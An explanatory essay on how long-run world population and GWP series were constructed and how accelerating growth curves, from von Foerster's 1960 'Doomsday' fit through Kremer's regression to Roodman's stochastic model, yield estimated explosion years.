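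A deeper problem is that most of today's goods did not exist in the past, which makes it unclear what a dollar of output meant then. Comparisons over time need a fixed set of relative prices, and the result depends on which year's prices are used. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) compares the biases of a 1990 benchmark, a 2011 benchmark and a method that combines several benchmarks. None of these fully captures improvements in product quality. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that a worker in 1800 needed 5.4 hours to earn 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about what an 18-watt bulb gives in an hour. In 1992 it took less than half a second. If other goods improved in even a roughly similar way, American real wages rose far more between 1800 and 1992 than the conventional estimate of about 13-fold. Nordhaus's low estimate was about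 40-fold and his high estimate about 190-fold.

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, tried to account for new kinds of goods in a world series. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods, so if the old goods make up only a quarter of current spending, output per person must have grown four times as much since 1800. De Long admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary and also published a series without the adjustment. World output grows about 234-fold from 1800 to 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it. Because both series use 1990 dollars, the adjustment lowers the earlier figures, reducing output in 10,000 BCE from $1.38 billion to $0.37 billion.

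Roodman left out the adjustment for new goods, reasoning that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800 and nobody can say by how much. An adjustment that starts in 1800 adds two doublings to the industrial era and none to earlier ones, which makes the industrial revolution look more abrupt. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses De Long's unadjusted figures. Leaving new goods out understates modern growth, but it treats all periods by the same rule.

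De Long also needed incomes for the years before 1820, when the Maddison estimates he was using began. He noticed that from the early 19th century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher, with each extra percentage point of annual population growth accompanying another $1,165 of income. The pattern resembles Thomas Malthus's argument that people who can barely feed themselves raise few children. De Long used it in reverse to infer income from population growth. If population grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster in one ancient century than in another, he took income to have been about $117 higher. He later wrote cheerfully of this kind of reasoning that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" (*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, Equitable Growth reprint, 2014).

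De Long derived his income figures before 1820 entirely from Kremer's population figures and a relationship observed in the industrial age. Roodman doubted that a pattern from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian poverty could describe the millennia before the escape. De Long's results also differ from estimates that Maddison published later. In Maddison's estimates, income slips from $467 to $453 over the first millennium and then rises to $566 by 1500. In De Long's, it rises from $404 to $494 and then barely changes.

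### How Roodman filled the gaps

Roodman's alternative is simpler. He set income for 10,000 BCE and earlier at $400 a year, Maddison's figure for subsistence. He used Maddison's estimates for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE as fixed points. Between them, he assumed that the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population.

Population rose from 265 million in 1000 CE to 438 million in 1500, a logarithmic increase of 0.503. By 1300 it had reached 360 million, an increase of 0.306, or 61% of the total. The procedure assumes that income had also covered 61% of its logarithmic distance from $453 to $625 by then, which gives $551 for 1300. Over these five centuries, a 1% rise in population goes with a 0.64% rise in income. The corresponding figures are 0.04% for the ten millennia before 1 CE and minus 0.07% for the first millennium CE. The relationship between population and income is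 not stable, and the procedure is only a convenient way to join the fixed points.

Roodman's interpolation is wrong for the Black Death because it assumes that average income falls when population falls. The plague killed so many people in the mid-14th century that land and work became plentiful for survivors, and historians think average incomes in Europe rose. In Roodman's series, income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. His own figures for France, which do not use the interpolation, rise by 26% over the same century. Roodman points out the flaw himself. It matters little for a curve that spans 12,000 years, but it would mislead anyone who used the series to study how economies respond to a catastrophe, because the interpolation assumes the response.

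To separate frontier growth from catch-up, Roodman wanted one long series for a frontier economy. He chose France, which was near the frontier in Roman and modern times and has unusually good records. From 1280 onwards, the estimates draw on wages and prices in documents such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral. The only earlier French estimate is for 1 CE, and for 5000 and 10,000 BCE Roodman copied the world average. France is an imperfect stand-in for the frontier even at 1 CE, when its estimated income per person was $1,050 in 2011 dollars and Roman Italy's was $1,407.

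Roodman took only the uncertainty estimates from HYDE. These are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% from 2000. He gave each observation a weight of 1/(1 + 2*h*²), where *h* is the uncertainty as a fraction. A figure for 10,000 BCE gets a weight of one-third, one for 1 CE about 0.47, and a recent one almost 1. HYDE's compilers did not say how likely the true value is to fall within their ranges. The reasoning behind the weights also assumes that errors at successive dates are independent, but figures that come from the same paragraph, or rely on the same guess about subsistence, share errors.

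### Evidence from archaeology and genetics

Physical remains could provide a check independent of McEvedy and Jones. Archaeologists have radiocarbon-dated many thousands of pieces of charcoal, bone and other organic matter. If more people leave more remains, the number of dated samples from each century is a rough index of population.

Many things besides population affect the count. Newberry points out that some deposits disappear over time. If half of them vanished every 5,000 years, a constant population would seem to double over that period, a false growth rate of 0.014% a year. That error would be large, because the true average between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE was probably only about 0.04%. Changes in behaviour are harder to correct for. A family that settles in a village may leave more behind than one that moves camp every month. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented at length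 on Garfinkel's work, distrusted radiocarbon counts because they are least reliable when people are changing how they live, and those are the periods of most interest.

Garfinkel considered the radiocarbon studies better evidence than the standard world series but gave about a one-in-three chance that they are useless for telling smooth acceleration from sudden steps. The studies often show isolated bursts of growth at different dates in different regions, which researchers tend to link to the start of intensive farming there. Garfinkel was unsure whether the researchers had defined "intensive" farming independently or had applied the label wherever population rose sharply. Newberry judged that archaeology in general can support estimates for particular regions and periods but is too patchy for world totals over many millennia.

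Researchers also use genetic evidence to estimate when the mutations in people alive today arose. A period that contributed many of them probably had a growing population. This method cannot supply world totals either, but a 2011 study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain used it to find that farming raised population growth fivefold compared with earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Ancient cemeteries also suggest a sharp rise in births after farming began, although higher mortality could have offset some of it.

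Skeletons provide a check on the income estimates. De Long argued from studies of height that people before industrialization were very poor. Adult men averaged about 63 inches, compared with 69 today, and heights show no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the industrial age. That fits the nearly flat incomes in the GWP series. But the foragers who lived just before farming were also about 69 inches tall, which suggests that they ate better than the farmers who followed them. In Roodman's series, income rises slightly with farming, from $400 to $444 by 1000 BCE. Either that rise is wrong or income in these tables is a poor measure of how well people lived.

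### Errors of a factor of two

With evidence like this, an error of a factor of two in an ancient figure is quite possible. An error of that size at one end of a period changes the estimated annual growth rate by ln 2, or 0.69, divided by the number of years. Over 10,000 years that is 0.007 percentage points, over 1,000 years 0.07 points, and over a century 0.7 points. Since growth before 1500 averaged less than 0.1% a year, the record gives some information about growth over many millennia but almost none about growth in a single century. The flat population from 200 to 500 CE and the small drop from 1300 to 1400 are both well within the margin of error, even if other evidence confirms that the plague was real.

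The next table applies this test to the main comparisons. The last column doubles or halves each pre-1900 figure, whichever most weakens the claim that growth sped up.

| Comparison | Annual growth in the series | Annual growth in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 300,000–10,000 BCE, then 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.0005%, then 0.037% | 0.001%, then 0.023% |
| GWP, 10,000 BCE–1 CE, then 1–1500 CE | 0.039%, then 0.083% | 0.053%, then −0.009% |
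| GWP, 1–1820 CE, then 1820–2019 CE | 0.12%, then 2.3% | 0.20%, then 2.0% |

Two accelerations are clear despite the uncertainty in the estimates. Growth after 1820 was at least ten times as fast as the average over the preceding 18 centuries, and population grew more than 20 times as fast after farming began as before. The farming result depends on Deevey's figures being roughly right, and the near-zero average for foragers may hide large rises and falls. The average growth rate in the farming era before 1 CE is also fairly reliable. The most extreme estimates in the Census Bureau's comparison imply population growth of between 0.028% and 0.060% a year.

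The acceleration between those two transitions depends heavily on the single figure for 1 CE, and a higher population estimate for that year can remove it. If world population then was above about 237 million, it grew more slowly from 1 to 1500 than it had over the previous ten millennia. All five estimates that McEvedy and Jones rejected are higher than that. With 300 million people at Maddison's income, GWP in 1 CE becomes $140 billion, and output grows at the same 0.045% a year before and after. Roodman checked his data by moving all the early figures in the same direction at once, which shifted his median explosion year by no more than four years, but this did not test the effect of an error confined to 1 CE.

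Christiano, who thinks growth accelerated more or less continuously, accepted that the figure for 1 CE could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and that an error of that size would "totally kill any inference about growth rates" around that date. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for his view. Garfinkel thinks that, given this uncertainty, the data fit a single transition around the industrial revolution at least as well as they fit continuous acceleration.

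## Fitting an accelerating curve and finding its explosion year

In the simplest curve that joins the slow growth of antiquity to the fast growth since 1820, the growth rate depends only on the size of the economy. Many people who have extrapolated the long record used some version of this curve. It has only two constants, which a reader can estimate with a calculator from four GWP figures.

### The equation and the time left

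Let y stand for output, or for population. The equation is:

growth rate = s·y^B

The constant s sets the overall pace of growth. B is the scale effect, the percentage rise in the growth rate for a 1% rise in y. When an economy becomes four times as large, its growth rate doubles if B is 0.5 and quadruples if B is 1.

The sign of B decides what kind of future the curve has:

- When B is below 0, larger economies grow more slowly. At B = −1, output rises by the same amount each year (100, 102, 104), so the percentage rate fades towards zero.
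- When B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential.
- When B is above 0, growth is superexponential and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

Any positive B is enough to make the curve reach infinity in finite time. In a long comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman complained that the debate had focused on whether B equals 1, the strictly hyperbolic case, when the important question is whether it exceeds 0. The economy described earlier, whose growth rate gains one percentage point with each doubling, does not reach infinity in finite time because its growth rate rises with the logarithm of its size, which increases more slowly than any positive power of size.

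To find the date, write the growth rate as (dy/dt)/y, so that dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Now follow the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy grows. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt. Substituting for dy/dt cancels every y and leaves −B·s, a constant. So y^(−B) falls along a straight line:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B·s·t

Here y₀ is today's output and t is the number of years from now. When the right-hand side reaches zero, y is infinite. That happens after y₀^(−B)/(B·s) years, and since s·y₀^B is today's growth rate, the expression simplifies:

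time left = 1/(B × current growth rate)

At 2% growth, the time left is 50 years if B is 1 and 100 years if B is 0.5. The formula holds at every point on the curve, so the growth rate doubles whenever the time left halves. Each doubling of output takes the same share of the time left when it starts, 1 − 2^(−B), which is half when B is 1 and 29% when B is 0.5.

### A fit by hand

Two periods are enough to estimate B. In Roodman's series, GWP rises from $1.60 billion in 10,000 BCE to $78.4 billion in 1 CE, a 49-fold increase. Dividing the natural logarithm of 49, 3.89, by 10,000 years gives average growth of 0.039% a year. From 1820 to 1913, GWP rises from $741 billion to $2,767 billion, an average of 1.42% a year.

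Each growth rate must be paired with a level of output. Because the equation works in ratios, the natural choice is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the starting and final values. This mean is $11.2 billion for the ancient period and $1,432 billion for the modern one. Between the two, output rose 128-fold and the growth rate rose 36-fold. B is the power to which 128 must be raised to give 36, and taking logarithms gives B = 3.59/4.85 = 0.74.

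If the later period is 1950 to 2019, growth averages 3.81% at a mean output of $19,789 billion, and B drops to 4.58/7.48, or 0.61. Using the ancient period, s is 0.000389/11.2^0.61, or about 0.000089. At 2019's output of $73,640 billion, growth on this curve is 8.5% a year. The time left is 1/(0.61 × 0.085), or about 19 years, so the explosion year is 2038.

The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of periods. All the dates start from actual output in 2019.

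| Earlier period | Later period | B | Growth the curve implies at 2019 output | Explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 1820–1913 | 0.74 | 26% | 2024 |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 1950–2019 | 0.61 | 8.5% | 2038 |
| 1820–1913 | 1950–2019 | 0.38 | 6.2% | 2061 |
| 1950–1973 | 2000–2019 | −0.16 | 3.5% | None |

The estimated explosion year gets later as the periods compared become more recent. If they all fall after 1950, there is no explosion year, because the growth rate fell over that time while output rose. The choice of periods can therefore produce an early date, a late one or none.

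The fourth column also depends on a choice of growth rate. GWP grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by an average of 3.5% a year from 2010, well below what the first three curves imply for an economy of that size. A forecaster could keep B from the long record but use the measured growth rate in the time-left formula. With 3.5%, the explosion year moves from 2024 to about 2057 for a B of 0.74, and from 2038 to about 2065 for a B of 0.61.

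Errors in the ancient figures have little effect here. Raising GWP in 1 CE to $140 billion, which was enough to remove the acceleration before 1500, changes B for the second row of the table only from 0.613 to 0.618, and the explosion year is still 2038. The higher figure raises both ancient growth and ancient output, and the two changes nearly cancel. The geometric mean is an approximation, but it also makes little difference. Solving the exact equation for the first two rows gives a B of 0.69 and 0.60 and shifts the dates by little more than a year.

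The fit is not evidence that the curve is right, since a curve with two constants can pass through any two growth rates. It also does badly on a rough check against the years in between. With a B of 0.61, output should have taken about 950 years to climb from its level in 1 CE to its level in 1820, but it took 1,819 years.

### The doomsday paper of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made the most famous use of the curve in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, credits André de Cailleux with noticing the pattern in 1951, but *Doomsday* gave a reason for it and drew out its absurd consequence.

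Their reasoning starts with animals that have unlimited food and no enemies. Each individual has a fixed chance of giving birth and of dying, so the population grows exponentially. In a real environment the animals compete, and crowding lowers the growth rate until the population levels off, as biologists had seen with fruit flies in milk bottles. Crowding makes the effect of size in the equation negative. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. If the coalition becomes wide enough, people stop competing with each other and humanity becomes a single player in a game against nature, which a larger coalition may play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and estimated from the data how steeply it rises.

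For data they searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They then checked whether the estimates were independent and dropped those they suspected of merely repeating one another. They wrote the solution of the equation in terms of the time left:

population = K/(years left)^k

The exponent k is 1/B. They fitted K, k and the explosion year by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. They got 179 billion for K, 0.990 ± 0.009 for k, and 2026.87 ± 5.50 for the year. B is therefore about 1.01, which makes the growth almost exactly hyperbolic. The curve was typically about 7% away from their data points.

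The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, which let them title the paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the choice of day was a joke, and he points to the date's margin of five and a half years. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and was using the prediction to argue for birth control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady, and estimates that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

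The paper also makes the serious claim that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. That would be impressive if true, but the paper does not show the calculations. It also does not explain how three unknowns were fitted before computers were common. Roodman guesses that the year was chosen informally and the other two constants were fitted afterward. Fitting them is easy once the year is fixed, because the logarithm of population then falls on a straight line against the logarithm of the years left.

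The fit looks worse against later estimates. For 1 CE, the formula gives about 95 million people, while Roodman's series has 168 million and the older estimates that McEvedy and Jones rejected start at 256 million. For 1000 CE, the formula gives 187 million, while Roodman's series has 265 million.

The date is also much less certain than ± 5.5 years suggests. Taagepera fitted the same kind of curve to the average of several population series, using only the years from 400 to 1900. This gave an explosion year of 1980 and an exponent k of 0.70, which makes B about 1.43. The curve stays within 5% of the estimates, except for a surge in 1200 and 1300, a shortfall after the Black Death and another surge around 1850. Other fits made between 1958 and 1979 gave dates from 2005 to 2027. Taagepera thinks those were all too late because they included data from after 1900, when growth had already begun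 to fall behind the curve. If so, that lag is part of the reason the date given in 1960 was plausible.

### Kremer's regression

Three decades later, the economist Kremer (1993) returned to the problem in *Population Growth and Technological Change* with a much longer population record, running from 1 million BCE to 1990. Roodman later drew on the same series. Kremer's theory is that more people produce more inventions, and inventions allow more people to live. It predicts that the growth rate of population is roughly proportional to its size, which is the case where B equals 1.

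Kremer tested the prediction on growth rates rather than on population levels over time. He divided the record into 37 periods, calculated average annual growth in each, and compared it with population at the start of the period. In the simplest version, he fitted a straight line to the 37 points. Growth rose by 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, and the line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population. Results were similar when he used only the years after 200 BCE, so they did not depend on the earliest, most speculative figures.

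That line also implies an explosion year, though Kremer did not calculate it. For the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, the line implies growth of 2.8% a year. At B = 1, the time left is 1/0.028, or about 36 years, which again gives 2026. Population was actually growing at about 1.8% a year in the 1980s. Kremer assumed that the 1960 forecast was a joke, and he made no such forecast himself because in the full version of his theory, rising incomes eventually lower the birth rate.

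He then let B take any value. The table gives his four estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically differ from the true value by chance if the model's assumptions held. The weighted versions give more weight to longer periods, because chance fluctuations average out more over a thousand years than over ten.

| Last period in the data | Weighted by length of period | Unweighted |
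|---|---|---|
| Starts in 1980 | 1.03 (0.08) | 1.43 (0.12) |
| Starts in 1960 | 1.22 (0.11) | 0.91 (0.10) |

In the second row, Kremer left out the last two periods because birth rates had started to fall. This raises the weighted estimate but lowers the unweighted one from 1.43 to 0.91, a drop of more than four standard errors from removing two of 37 observations. He warned readers to take the estimates "with a grain of salt" because a wide range of values fitted almost equally well. His results strongly suggest that B was above 0 over the whole record, but they give only weak support for any particular value.

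Kremer also asked whether bad data could have created the pattern. Random errors should weaken it. If historians set the population of some year too low, growth from that year to the next will look too fast, and low population will seem to go with rapid growth. He was more worried that the historians had a theory in mind when they chose their numbers. He judged that if McEvedy and Jones had a theory, it was that population grows in bursts followed by plateaus, which would not favour his model. But their figures for the millennia after 5000 BCE seem to come from a paragraph that describes population growth as speeding up, so his argument does not apply to the whole series.

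### Why a close fit can mislead

We can't test a claim that population equals some curve plus an error unless we also state what the errors should look like. Otherwise, as Roodman pointed out in his comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, every curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error can account for whatever the curve misses. The usual assumption is that the errors average zero and that each one is unrelated to the one before.

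A wrong curve will usually violate the assumption that successive errors are unrelated. For example, if an S-shaped curve flattens out in 1950, when real population kept climbing, every error after 1950 has the same sign and is larger than the last. The curve may still lie close to most of the data, but the run of errors in one direction shows that it has the wrong shape. This is why statisticians check whether successive errors are related before they trust a fit.

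Kremer checked whether successive errors were related, which almost no one else in this literature has done. He used the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated and falls towards 0 when each resembles the last. For the two weighted estimates of B it was 0.86 and 0.89, a clear sign that the errors were related. He suggested that the relationship might have changed around 200 BCE. Allowing for a break then, and another in 1970, raised the statistic to 1.73 for the years in between. But the theory is appealing because one equation covers a million years, and adding two breaks removes much of that appeal. Related errors also mean that the data contain less independent information than the number of observations suggests, so the standard errors in the table are probably too small.

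The problem is worse for fits to population levels, such as the one from 1960. A plague that kills a third of a continent leaves population below the curve for generations. Several estimates in a row are then low for the same reason, but least squares treats each as independent evidence. Regressions on growth rates, like Kremer's, avoid much of this because each period starts from the actual population at the end of the last one.

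They still have a subtler fault, which is that a shock changes later growth. In the earlier example, an economy of size 100 initially grows at 1% a year with B = 1 and explodes in year 100. Suppose a disaster removes 10% of it at the start, or a windfall adds 10%, and there are no further shocks.

| Size at the start | Size in year 50 | Size in year 80 | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 164 | 321 | Year 111 |
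| 100 | 200 | 500 | Year 100 |
| 110 | 244 | 917 | Year 91 |

The gaps widen unevenly over time. By year 80 the unlucky economy is 36% below the middle path and the lucky one is 83% above it. Errors should therefore be larger over long periods than short ones, with more extreme values on the high side. Ordinary least squares instead assumes the same symmetrical error distribution for every observation. Kremer noted in passing that a shock in one period affects growth in the next, but his method doesn't account for it.

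The length of the periods also distorts the fit, even without shocks. Kremer compared average growth over each period with population at its start, but on an accelerating curve growth speeds up during the period. The longer the period, the more growth he credits to the smaller starting population. When he kept only periods of about 200 years, the estimated effect of an extra billion people on growth more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.11 percentage points. He expected an increase for this reason, but the slope of the line still depends partly on the dates for which historians made estimates.

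Roodman measured some of the harm these faults do by simulating thousands of artificial histories, in which B was 0.552 and random shocks fed into later growth, and applying Kremer's least-squares method to them. The estimates of B were too high by only 0.019 on average, but they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for a method that models the shocks explicitly. The test favours the second method, because Roodman generated the histories from the model it assumes. Even so, the test suggests that least squares mainly makes the estimate imprecise, and does not create acceleration where there was none.

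### Whether the takeoff is an illusion

*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016) argues that if one smooth curve describes the whole record, there may be no industrial revolution to explain. A hyperbolic curve follows the same equation throughout, and no point on it marks a change from one kind of growth to another. But on an ordinary graph it stays almost flat for centuries and then shoots up, so readers see a long stagnation and a sudden takeoff. Nielsen was arguing against the economist Oded Galor's theory that economies escaped abruptly from stagnation.

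Nielsen plots 1 divided by output. When B is 1, this quantity falls in a straight line, as derived above, and any change in the growth pattern should appear as a bend. Using Maddison's figures, he found that 1 divided by world output follows such a line from 1000 to 1955, with the explosion projected for 1972. Growth then slowed, and the data departed from the line. He concluded that the industrial revolution had no effect on the path of the world economy.

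Nielsen is right that a steep rise at the end of a curve doesn't prove that anything new happened there. But his conclusion about the industrial revolution does not follow, because his graph could hardly have revealed one. As he acknowledges, taking reciprocals magnifies differences when output is small and shrinks them when it is large. His line gives world output of about $1,980 billion in 1913, while Roodman's series, which rests largely on the same Maddison figures, has $2,767 billion, 40% more. On a plot of reciprocals, that discrepancy takes up less than 2% of the vertical distance between the years 1000 and 1955, so the points still seem to lie on the line.

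The curve's poor fit is visible in growth rates but not in the plot. From 1820 to 1913, as industry spread, recorded world output grew by 1.4% a year, about 40% faster than the 1.0% on Nielsen's curve. Roodman, who also fits a single smooth curve, found output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 surprisingly high given what came before.

The evidence from before the industrial revolution is thin as well. Maddison's world figures have no entries between 1000 and 1500, so a single point supports the first five centuries of the line, and the figure for 1 CE is 77% away from the line. Nielsen also chose different dates for each region: 1500 to 1900 for Western Europe, 1000 to 1890 for Eastern Europe, and 1 to 1870 for the former Soviet Union. Choosing the period in which the points look straight makes it much easier to find a straight line. He needed two lines for Africa, with a sharp change around 1820 that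 he attributes to colonisation.

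## Turning the curve into a probability distribution: Roodman's model

A fitted curve gives a single explosion year, but a forecaster using growth history as an outside view needs to know how likely each path is, including those on which output stalls or falls. Roodman's model estimates these probabilities by adding random variation at every moment to the accelerating curve, in which the growth rate is s·y^B.

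### Why chance belongs inside the growth process

A shock to an economy changes its later growth as well as its current size, as in the earlier example of an economy that loses 10% of its size. Roodman imagines an epidemic or a change of climate that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The easiest way to add chance to the curve is to let each observation differ from it by a random amount, but this leaves out the effect of a shock on later growth.

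The uneven spacing of the GWP figures adds to the difficulty. The first two since 10,000 BCE are 5,000 years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. A rule for errors over a short gap does not apply to a long one, because luck early in the gap affects growth later in it.

The solution is to write a rule for each instant and add up its effects over longer periods. The mathematics for this is stochastic calculus, which Kiyosi Itô developed in the mid-20th century and economists later used to price stock options. Roodman borrowed ideas from one of those economists, John Cox. Roodman also hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty.

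### The equation, term by term

Let Y be GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. Over a very short time dt, output changes by dY:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Dividing by Y turns these amounts into growth rates, which are easier to read:

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + σ·Y^(B/2) × random noise

- The term s·Y^B is the accelerating part. People reinvest some of their output in whatever makes them productive, and s reflects both how much they reinvest and how well it works.
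- The constant δ is a rate of gain or loss that does not depend on size. A negative δ stands for depreciation, such as buildings that decay or techniques that people forget.
- The noise comes from dW, a step in a Wiener process, which is a continuous random walk. Each step is independent of everything before it. The variance of the walk equals the time elapsed, so it typically strays ten times as far in a century as in a year.
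- The factor σ·Y^(B/2) sets the size of the noise. It contains B, so the noise grows with the economy.

The next table gives numerical results from the equation, using Roodman's preferred values: s = 0.000147, B = 0.552, δ = −0.0000337 and σ = 0.00457.

| Year whose output is used | GWP (billion 1990 dollars) | Growth per year before noise | Typical random deviation in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
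| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.016% | 0.5 points |
| 1 CE | 78.4 | 0.16% | 1.5 points |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.56% | 2.8 points |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.7% | 4.9 points |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1% | 10 points |

The estimated depreciation rate is so low that an economy without reinvestment would take about 20,000 years to lose half its output. Rates this low make no sense for machines or skills, as Roodman notes, but they could describe a stock of ideas. The standard error is nearly four times the estimate, so the data can't distinguish δ from zero.

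### The change of variable and what it costs

Most equations with this kind of randomness have no exact solution. Roodman chose the form of the noise so that a substitution would make his equation solvable. The new variable is X = Y^(−B), the quantity that falls in a straight line on the simple curve and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. With chance and depreciation included, Itô's rules give:

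dX = (−δB·X − B·s + ½σ²B(B+1))dt + σB·√X·dW

The term −B·s is the same steady fall as before. The term with σ² is a small upward correction. It is needed because X is a curved function of Y, so random gains and losses in Y do not quite cancel in X. Depreciation also pushes X upward, most strongly when X is large, meaning the economy is small. The noise is proportional to the square root of X, so it shrinks as X falls.

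These terms are enough to estimate the explosion year by hand. X was 0.77 in 10,000 BCE and had fallen to 0.00206 by 2019. Its steady fall, after the small correction, was 0.0000723 a year. Dividing 0.00206 by 0.0000723 gives about 28 years, which puts the explosion around 2047.

The mathematician William Feller studied the equation for X in 1951, and finance economists have used a version of it, the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model, for interest rates since 1985. Given the value of X today, a formula gives the exact probability distribution of X at any later time, which can be converted into a distribution for output. A researcher can therefore fit the model without running simulations for every trial set of constants. The link to Feller's equation also guarantees that a solution exists, whereas standard theorems don't guarantee one when growth can speed up without limit.

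The modeler must decide what happens at X = 0, where output is infinite. The path can either bounce back, returning output to finite levels, or stop there, making the explosion permanent. Roodman tried both versions on each series, and the one with a permanent explosion always fitted better.

The substitution requires the same B to govern both growth and noise. If the accelerating part of growth quadruples, the noise must double, whatever happened in the real economy. At 2019's output, the preferred estimates imply growth of 7.1%, give or take 10 percentage points, so the world economy would shrink by more than 3% or grow by more than 17% in about one year in three. In Roodman's own data, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%, so the model clearly misjudges the role of chance in the modern economy. Roodman acknowledges that the restriction may lead the model to misjudge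 how much chance there has been in economic history.

Using only one variable also has drawbacks. A model needs at least two variables to show how population and income per person held each other in check for millennia. Roodman warns that a model with one may be unable to reproduce both the long period of almost no growth and the recent takeoff. Its forecast also depends only on the level of output in 2019, not on how fast output was growing at the time.

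### Fitting 35 steps of history

The preferred data consist of 36 GWP figures from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. Each step from one figure to the next counts as an observation, which gives 35 observations. Of these steps, 23 end in 1700 or earlier.

In the step from 1 CE to 200 CE, for example, output starts at $78.4 billion. With the preferred constants, the median for 200 CE is about $107 billion, with a 10% chance of less than about $80 billion and a 10% chance of more than about $150 billion. The range is wider on the high side because early luck compounds. The recorded figure is $88.0 billion, and the formula gives the probability density at that value. Roodman repeated this for every step, starting each from the recorded figure, as in Kremer's regression. He gave less weight to uncertain early figures and searched for the constants that made the whole sequence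 most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

Roodman compared this method with least squares on artificial histories. He started each history at $1.6 billion and sampled it with the same relative gaps as the real record. The true B was 0.552, and the maximum likelihood estimates of it had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for least squares. The standard error of B for the real data is 0.049, almost the same as the standard deviation in the test, so the stated precision is right if the model is correct. Least squares could easily give an estimate anywhere between 0.42 and 0.69, a range that covers nearly all the values Roodman obtained from different versions of the GWP data.

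Roodman also used the fitted equation to simulate alternative histories, and plotted twenty that begin with the real output of 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. He compares the dips in output to "statistical Black Deaths". Across all possible histories, the median explosion year is 1527, about five centuries ago. The fact that no explosion has happened yet is still consistent with the model, because the standard error of that date is more than 3,000 years.

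Roodman produced the full distribution by simulating 10,000 histories, each with a slightly different set of constants drawn from the range the data allow. The distribution accounts for random events in history and the imprecision of the estimates but, as he says in a footnote, not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, although growth in the 19th century was faster than the model can easily explain and growth since 1960 has been slower. Roodman called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, though he joked that this distinction was worth little.

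### Four estimates of the explosion year

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. They differ in when they start and in whether, after 1950, they include every year or only every tenth year and 2019. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Observations | B | Median explosion year | Probability of no explosion, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
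| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 5 × 10^−139 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 38 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 7 × 10^−44 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 4 × 10^−154 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 35 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 8 × 10^−70 |

He mildly prefers the last row, which starts in 10,000 BCE. Starting then leaves out the time before language and removes an inconsistency in the longer series, where the futures simulated from the first figure conflict with those simulated from the last.

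He justifies using every tenth year by pointing to the business cycle. Output tends to grow quickly after a recession, when it is low, and slowly after a boom, when it is high. In annual data this looks as if higher output caused slower growth. Since only the modern, high-output part of the record has annual figures, the effect lowers the estimate of B for all of history.

That argument is reasonable, but it implies that the equation does not hold at every time scale. If it did, the spacing of the data would not matter, and adding years would only make the estimate more precise. Instead, adding them lowers B from 0.55 to 0.43 and moves the median explosion year by 26 years, more than three times the preferred date's standard error of 8 years. That standard error therefore understates the uncertainty, even for someone who accepts the basic approach.

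The 8 years measure uncertainty about the median explosion date, not the spread of possible dates. Roodman's 95% range for the median is 16 years either side of 2047. If the constants are exactly right, only chance affects the date, and the formula puts 80% of explosions between about 2040 and 2055. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the same model to estimate a more useful date, the first year in which GWP grows by more than 30%. The median was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

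All these dates assume 7.1% annual growth, the rate the equation gives for an economy of 2019's size. Growth has actually averaged 3.5% since 2010. At that rate, the time-left formula gives 2071 instead of 2047, so whether growth promptly returns to the long-run curve makes a 24-year difference to the forecast.

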